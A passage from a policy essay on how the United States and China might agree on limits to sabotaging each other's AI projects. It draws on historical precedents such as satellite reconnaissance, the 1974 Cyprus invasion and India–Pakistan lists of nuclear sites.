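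Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Bull, as quoted in Saass22 Wiki, describes how a working rule can become an established practice, then a moral principle and finally a law. Satellite spying followed a similar path. The Soviet Union first called it illegal, then tolerated it once it had satellites of its own, and finally accepted it in the missile agreements of 1972. But every attempt to establish a rule about sabotage would risk a war, whereas satellites passed overhead thousands of times without hurting anyone.

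### What rivals would have to agree

The limits that states have traditionally placed on war suggest what an agreement on AI would need to contain.

| Limit | Position today | What an agreement would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use force | Any government that can, often in secret | Which governments may act, and that they must admit it |
| For what cause | Each government decides for itself | A forbidden kind of AI research, with inspectors who apply the same test to everyone |
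| By what means | The general laws of war | A warning, time to comply, the loss of chip supplies, and only then damage to the project itself |
| How far it may spread | Data centres and chip factories in many countries are exposed | No attacks on other countries, power grids, hospitals or nuclear command systems |

Each government would also have to accept in advance that others could use limited force against its own laboratories, and promise not to treat such an attack as the start of a war. The understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions would not help, because a human can order an attack on a data centre.

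Such a bargain fits the philosopher George Mavrodes's view of the rules of war, which Williams discusses. Mavrodes saw the rules as something like a contract, which each side keeps because it benefits from the other's restraint and may abandon if the other breaks it. Williams thinks Bull would have rejected this as a full account of the rules, but Bull did believe that armies would obey them only if both sides did. Reciprocity could work between the United States and China because each has expensive data centres to lose. It would protect the Emirates less, because they host data centres for an American company but could not make a comparable threat in return.

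A treaty that permits force can be dangerous if it leaves each party to decide when to use it. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution of newly independent Cyprus, and each reserved the right to act alone to restore it. After a Greek-backed coup in 1974, Turkey invoked this right and invaded. The invasion did not restore the constitution, and Turkish troops are still in the north of the island. An AI agreement would need independent inspectors to decide whether a state had broken the rules, and a clear point at which the other states had to stop using force.

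Washington and Beijing are a long way from accepting anything like this. If they agreed to forbid an activity and let inspectors look for it, the inspections would probably restrain developers more than the threat of sabotage would. The threat would matter mainly if one side expelled the inspectors.

The United States and China could more easily agree on what not to attack. In 1988 India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites every January, even in years when their armies were fighting. The United States and China could draw up a similar list of data centres, starting with those that hospitals and banks rely on. If the list also included the largest training sites, each country would have less fear of being bombed by the other, and its developers would have one less reason to stop building frontier AI.
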